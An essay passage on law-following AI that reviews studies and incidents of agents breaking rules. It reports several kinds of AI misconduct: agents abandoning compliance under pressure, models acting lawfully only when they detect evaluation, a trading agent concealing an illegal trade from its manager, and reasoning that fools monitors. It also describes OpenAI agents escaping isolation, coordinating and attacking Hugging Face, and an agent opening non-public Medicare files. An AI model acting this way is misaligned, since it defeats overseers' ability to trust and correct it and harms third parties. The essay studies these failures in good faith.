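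Okamoto and colleagues found that models that had chosen an uncertified supplier often switched to a certified one when an employee asked, "can you double-check that?" Models that had chosen a certified supplier stayed with it 80 to 100 per cent of the time. GLM 4.7 Flash, however, tended to keep its wrong choices and abandon its right ones. The question helps only if somebody asks it before the company places the order. Okamoto and colleagues recommend monitoring every transaction, because no model always complied and a single violation can carry serious legal risk.

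Pressure can undo these gains. When the prompt mentioned a regulation and a small fine but did not explicitly tell the model to obey the law, an employee's claim of an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. An instruction to follow the law "regardless of user request" fully restored compliance in only one model. An agent might correct an error after a tenant objects, then reverse the correction when a landlord is in a hurry.

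These experiments only partly test recoverability. Unlike a colleague's question, a tribunal ruling is binding and should also govern later cases. A better test would let an agent make a legal mistake, give it an adverse ruling, and check whether it repays the tenant, corrects similar charges and keeps to the ruling when the landlord complains.

Agents may also behave better in tests than in actual use. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to look lawful during evaluation but behaves differently when oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which capable models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. In her view, the main difficulty is getting an agent to act reliably on any constraint, and choosing law over values does not remove that difficulty.

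Okamoto and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making their test look like an ordinary workplace chat. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes another improvement, a benchmark called MAC-Bench, which gives agents tasks that conflict with a regulation and examines every step they take. This could expose an agent that breaks a rule along the way and then submits a result that looks lawful.

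The records may also be misleading. In a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 acted as a trading agent under pressure to perform, made an illegal insider trade and hid its real reason from its manager. The purchasing models, by contrast, mostly explained their choices openly. An overseer can correct an open violation much more easily than a concealed one, even though neither is an honest mistake.

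### When narrow training has broad effects

Misreading the deposit rule in one letter does not make an agent dishonest about anything else. But developers often train models on examples of past work, and training on bad examples can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including claims that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

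Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Without such a reason, the model apparently learned both to write bad code and to behave like the kind of assistant that would secretly give bad code to a trusting user.

OpenAI researchers followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained models on deliberately incorrect advice in one field at a time, such as law, health or car maintenance. Even subtly wrong advice in a single field could make a model misbehave broadly. The researchers linked this change to patterns of activity inside the model, one of which was also strongly active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

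Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in *Thought Crime*, which studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of the paper's three new training sets contained harmful legal advice. In their reasoning, the trained models sometimes wrote open plans to deceive the user. In other cases they wrote innocent-sounding justifications, and automated monitors that read the reasoning often missed the problem.

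These experiments are direct evidence that legal errors can spread to other behavior. Suppose a developer trains its next letting agent on 6,000 letters from the current one, many of which overcharge tenants. The new agent might learn only a wrong rule about repainting, or it might also learn to take advantage of people who trust it. If the letters show an agent openly trying to apply the law, the comparison with the security class gives some reason to expect that the new agent would learn only the wrong rule. But the training examples in these studies were deliberately harmful, so it is unclear how far honest mistakes would have the same effect.

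The experiments also make the two kinds of error harder to separate, because training on wrong legal answers produced wrong values. Wang and colleagues found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored a model's normal behaviour. The developer has to notice the change before repairing it. The same remedy would also work for a fault that began with a moral error.

### Two breaches by OpenAI agents in 2026

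From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This shows that a fault can spread through communication between agents as well as through shared training. The other 500 or so did not join, so the agents did not all respond to the same situation in the same way.

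METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked, so the break-in was probably not an error of legal judgment. Agents that break into a company's systems for that purpose are pursuing a goal without regard to the law, and better knowledge of computer crime statutes would not necessarily have stopped them. An agent in a hacking exercise could instead mistake a real company for a permitted target, but that would be a mistake of fact.

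OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, after the agents had been contained, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating several AI companies, though Axios reported that that inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Investigations can establish who was responsible, but neither of these is a court ruling that the agents or OpenAI broke the law.

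The other breach took longer to discover. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later. It told the government on 10 September and faced a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

The dates alone don't show what kind of fault this was. An investigator would also need the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. If the agent assumed it could lawfully read any file the portal let it open, it may have made an error of legal judgment, much like the agents that assumed their users had the rights to every image in a folder. If it never considered whether it had permission, it made no legal judgment to get wrong. If it knew the files were off limits and opened them because they were useful for its task, it was indifferent to the law.

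Both incidents came to light within weeks or months, far sooner than the government accepted that Robodebt was unlawful. But recovery also depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Returning the 400 euros for repainting is relatively easy. A developer can block an agent's access to a portal, and a government can warn the people whose information it holds, but neither can undo the reading of a confidential file.

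An agent that was trying to comply could have shortened the delay in the Medicare case by stopping and telling OpenAI the same day it recognised that the files were not public. Such a report would be useful whether the agent had misread a statute or failed to check. Developers could test whether agents make such reports by planting files that the agents have no permission to open.

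## Where the law is silent, unjust or unenforced

An AI agent can read the law correctly, obey it and still do serious harm. The law may not cover what the agent does, it may require something wrong, or it may protect people only while somebody enforces it. These failures involve no error of legal judgment, so the law's ways of correcting and excusing such errors don't help.

### Gaps and new cases

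When Cullen O'Keefe proposed law-following AI in 2022, a reader objected that people write laws for the technology they have. An AI system that built spacecraft under today's building codes, for example, would use fire-resistant materials where there is no oxygen to feed a fire. The reader's harder example was mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind onto a computer. The system might class this as murder and never do it. It might class it as medicine and spend years at medical school, even though it had worked out the technique in five minutes. If it found no law on the subject, it might upload anyone at any time. The reader wanted people to think the question through rather than let the wording of an old statute decide it.

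O'Keefe replied that an agent need not follow every law, and that designers should choose carefully which ones it follows. He said an agent that could not tell whether uploading was murder should say so and wait for someone to clarify the law. He thought such an agent was more likely to leave the decision to people than one that ignored the law.

The reader then imagined a patient who asks for a cure for her cancer and has never heard of uploading. An agent fails her if it keeps quiet about a good treatment because of a legal technicality. But nobody wants an agent that begins every plan by persuading people to make things legal. Stopping to ask is safe only if the agent puts the question fairly, and O'Keefe's Counselor depends on the same honesty.

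The agent also asks only when it is in doubt. Suppose 50 landlords own 5,000 flats in a town, and each uses an agent to set rents. Every agent learns that the others match an increase within a day, so none gains by keeping rents low. Rents rise by 100 euros a month per flat, and tenants pay an extra 6 million euros a year. Competition law forbids agreements to fix prices, but it often doesn't cover firms that merely watch and copy one another. If local law clearly allows this, the agents correctly estimate almost no chance of illegality, and the plan passes any threshold for legal risk.

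Kolt and colleagues list price-fixing among the risks that legal alignment could reduce, if the law covers the conduct. They add that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people, and that something harmless when a person does it can be damaging when AI systems do it much faster or on a much larger scale.

### How much of what people value is in the law

John Nay, a researcher in law and computing, makes a far stronger claim for the law. He treats it mainly as information about what people want, whether or not anyone enforces it against machines. The LessWrong discussion *learning societal values from law as part of an agi* quotes his conclusion that the actions of an advanced AI that learns law "will not cause states of the world that dramatically diverge from human preferences". Nay argues that legislators risk losing their seats if they misjudge public opinion, that courts test rules against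 real disputes, and that ethics has no accepted process for settling disagreements.

A reader replies in the same discussion that the deadly difficulty is getting an AI to care what people want, and that understanding them does not guarantee this. That is also the usual reply to Barnett's argument about GPT-4. But even an AI that cared about everything in the statute book would not care about much of what people value. Of the goods on Frankena's list, the law protects life, health and reputation fairly directly, but hardly any statute requires adventure or beauty. No legislature has ever had a reason to prohibit the endless repetition of one perfect experience, Yudkowsky's example of a ruined future.

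A later statement of the approach, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (2025), concedes that law reflects the structure of political power and aggregates human values imperfectly, but defends it as the most democratic expression of those values available. That is a good reason to prefer law to a company's own list of principles, but it doesn't show that an agent guided only by law would stay close to what people want.

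Kolt and colleagues make the weaker claim that law contains only a small part of a community's values, and that obeying it is "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe and ethical AI.

What the law leaves out matters less if the agent treats the law as a constraint. Statutes barely cover friendship or religion, partly because legislatures leave people free to run those parts of their lives. If an agent respects people's liberty and property, people can find friends and novelty for themselves, and nobody has to describe these goods to a machine. This works only while people keep enough freedom and resources to provide for themselves.

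### Moral words in legal rules

Many rules tell people to act reasonably, fairly or in good faith. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) compares AI models with judges, who have to decide what such words mean. A judge starts with statutes and looks for a pattern in earlier cases. If several readings fit the cases equally well, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. Hart described this as striking a balance between competing interests.

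Legal theorists disagree about what a judge does when the legal sources don't settle a case. Positivists such as Hart hold that law depends on social facts, for instance what a legislature enacted, so the judge is adding to the law. Ronald Dworkin held that the law includes the moral principles that best fit and justify past decisions, so the judge is still working out what the law already is. On Dworkin's view, an AI agent with a wrong idea of fairness will get the law wrong. On the positivist view, the agent may read the law correctly and then make a moral mistake where the law leaves it a choice, though the person affected is unlikely to notice the difference.

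In negligence law, an error in values can also be an error of law. Under one American test, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose a landlord could repair a handrail for 300 euros, and there is a 2 per cent chance that without the repair someone will fall and need 10,000 euros of medical treatment. The expected loss is 200 euros, so she may leave the rail as it is. But if the pain of a broken hip counts as another 10,000 euros of harm, the expected loss is 400 euros, and she is negligent if she does nothing. An agent that leaves out the pain can get this wrong even if it knows the formula and all the facts.

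Legal and moral errors therefore can't be cleanly separated. This partly helps the case for law, because a court can correct this kind of moral mistake as it would any other misreading. Past decisions about handrails also limit how far the agent can go wrong, and an agent that predicts what a court would decide can use the court's valuation of pain. Its predictions are least reliable in new kinds of case, where there are few decisions to learn from.

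### Unjust laws

In 1950, South Africa's parliament passed the Group Areas Act, which let the government reserve parts of cities for particular racial groups. An AI letting agent in Johannesburg that understood and obeyed the Act would have turned Black families away from flats in white areas. Better legal judgment would have led it to turn away more families, and if it had misread the Act and let a family in, the outcome would have been better.

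Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned AI system clearly will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. The agent must be able to recognise such laws, even when they have harmless names, so its designers must give it some moral judgment as well as the law. Kolt and colleagues find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it by voting. An agent that chose which laws to follow could make the law less certain and less equal, and might eventually weaken the rule of law. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as a possible standard. These rights are written down in treaties that courts have interpreted, but a government that passes oppressive laws may well ignore those courts.

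The way an agent disobeys also affects how much harm its mistakes do. If it openly declines to help a landlord let a flat because it wrongly believes a law is unjust, she can let the flat herself. An agent that secretly falsifies records to defeat a law it considers unjust can do much more harm when it is wrong, and people will take longer to find out.

Law-following agents should refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, which Kolt and colleagues count among the main reasons to build them. They offer less protection against rulers who change the law first. In March 1933, with many deputies in custody or in hiding, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament. An agent that accepted the vote as valid would have had to treat the decrees that followed as law. Human officials can stall or leak documents. Too few did so in Germany,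 but a state staffed by obedient agents would lose even this check on its rulers.

Some disobedience also improves the law. In 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. The next year, federal courts struck down segregation on the city's buses in a case that other Black women had brought. An automated bus that would not move until everyone sat where the law required would have made such protests harder. Kolt and colleagues cite the view that one of the law's strengths is that people can resist it, and warn that AI systems that never contested the law could create worse problems than systems that sometimes did.

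### Laws written for partial enforcement

Lawmakers often set penalties on the assumption that most offenders will not be caught. Suppose a city fines landlords 2,000 euros for registering a tenancy late, and inspectors catch one late registration in 20. Registering late then costs a landlord 100 euros on average. If the city starts using AI agents that catch every case, the average rises to 2,000 euros, although nobody has voted for a harsher law.

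Perfect compliance can cause trouble too. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit during a medical emergency, when most people would want a driver to exceed it. The legal defence of necessity covers some of these cases, but informal tolerance covers many more, and a designer who works only from the statutes will miss that tolerance.

### Hanson's argument for law over values

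Robin Hanson's 2009 argument for putting law ahead of shared values does not require law to contain everything people care about. He compares choosing what future robots should be like with choosing a country to retire to. Most people would want a country with people they already know and like, low prices for the things they enjoy, and protection from theft and violence, and few would choose by how the locals answer surveys about their values.

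While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson thinks people should want them to be able, peaceful and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Later, when people have little to sell and live on their savings like retirees, they will depend on robots respecting property rights. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, he expects human savings to buy a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world. Differences in values would have minor effects, such as more crowded hiking trails if robots also like hiking. He concedes that newcomers could be a threat if they could vote the law away or were unhappy enough to revolt.

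Hanson returns to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. He argues that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who have little in common, and that these depend more on commitments and on monitoring important acts than on sympathy. He accepts that war and theft would remain risks, and that richer newcomers may outbid everyone else for scarce things without committing any crime. When cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep, but Hanson thinks that modest savings and secure property rights would spare people's descendants that fate.

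Whether they would depends on what becomes scarce. Suppose a family's income from savings is 20,000 euros a year and grows by 3 per cent annually, while its rent starts at 6,000 euros and grows by 6 per cent because robots compete for the land. Rent takes 30 per cent of the family's income at first, 95 per cent after 40 years and all of it after 42. A family that owned its home would be much safer. So Hanson's argument works only if people own the right things before the robots become rich and the law protects what they own.

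### What keeps the law in force

A retiree's neighbours need the police and the courts as much as she does, and most would feel sorry for her if someone robbed her. Machines much more powerful than people might have neither reason to uphold the law. Katja Grace initially thought this made Hanson's view unlikely, but she partly changed her mind after considering what keeps the law stable.

She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. Anyone who wants to break the commitment has to recruit allies who together hold most of the power before somebody reports the plot. Recruits also have reason to hesitate, because a majority that has robbed one minority will find it easier to rob another, and the recruits could belong to the next one. Neither obstacle depends on human sympathy, so both might also constrain machines.

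If so, people could be weak and still be safe, provided that many machines share the power. Suppose people have 10 per cent of all power and each of 100 machines has 0.9 per cent. A plot then needs 56 machines to hold a majority. If each of the 55 recruits has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none of them does is only 6 per cent. But if three machines have 30 per cent each, the plotter needs just one ally, and the chance that the plot stays secret is 95 per cent. The chance is also 95 per cent with 100 machines if they are copies of one model and would all make the same decision.

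Real agents fall somewhere in between. About 500 of OpenAI's agents stayed out of the Hugging Face attack, but if any of them tried to raise the alarm, nobody responded quickly.

Grace adds that an obvious line between people and machines would make a plot easier, because each machine could expect the others to take its side. She and Hanson therefore both want people and machines to live under the same laws. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a separate criminal code for AI agents, which is in tension with this view. A stricter code seems sensible for a letting agent that owns nothing and can be switched off, but for machines with power and interests of their own, it could draw the line that Grace wants to avoid.

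Her other response to Hanson is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a more intelligent agent has good values, because they can't predict what good values would lead it to do. She still accepts that machines that truly wanted what people want would be far better than machines that merely traded with them. Outsiders can, with some effort, establish whether a company gives its staff proper toilet breaks, but it is almost impossible to establish whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. This is a good argument for rules that outsiders can check, though a moral rule such as "never lie to a tenant" would have much of the same advantage.

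Grace thinks it is right to focus on values if one system will quickly control everything. Her defence of law applies where no agent or small alliance can overpower everyone else. Kolt and colleagues are hopeful that law can govern even superhuman systems, partly because it has managed to govern multinational corporations and large bureaucracies. But those organisations act through people, whom the police can arrest.

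O'Keefe's proposal could extend the protection further, since a law-following agent is supposed to obey even when nobody can punish it. People would then be relying on what designers had built into the agent. One of Hanson's readers asked why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law would not also give them other values, such as non-violence.

### Agents that help to make the law

An agent that always obeys the law protects people only as well as the law does. Kolt and colleagues describe AI systems that draft legislation, interpret it and write judicial opinions. If such systems shape the rules that bind them, they are in effect writing their own law without legitimate authority. Kolt and colleagues compare this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. They suggest limiting AI's role in lawmaking and leaving the important decisions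 to people.

Nay's argument also depends on people making the law, since law made by machines would no longer be evidence of what people want. This condition may be hard to enforce. If a minister approves a 900-page bill drafted by an agent after only an hour with it, she has formally made the decision but probably doesn't know what the bill does. Lobbying by agents could also make the law less reliable evidence of what people want. If landlords can afford more of it than tenants, the law may gradually shift in their favour without anyone misreading or breaking it.

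### A smaller loss or a slower one

The earlier example of an agent that divides 100 units among four goods but ignores novelty helps compare this danger with the fragility thesis. Value is measured by the geometric mean, so the best possible score is 25, and the agent's own plan scores zero. If property law reserves 20 of the units for people, who spend them all on novelty, and the agent divides the other 80 equally among health, knowledge and friendship, the score is 24.8. The law prevents nearly all of the loss, even though no statute mentions novelty and the agent still ignores it.

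This is the strongest case for Hanson's view, and it assumes that the reserved share stays the same. The table shows what happens if lawful changes to property law and taxes transfer 10 per cent of people's remaining share to the agent each year.

| Years | Units people control | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24.8 |
| 15 | 4.1 | 19.1 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 13.2 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 7.9 |

So the loss is much smaller than the fragility thesis predicts if the law holds, but slower and no smaller if the law gives way. A slow loss is still better than a sudden one, because people may be able to reverse the changes while they control the legislature. But they would have to act early, because after 15 years they have lost four fifths of the resources they could use to resist, even though the score has fallen by less than a quarter. Hardly anyone would notice the first year's change, which lowers the score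 by less than 1 per cent.
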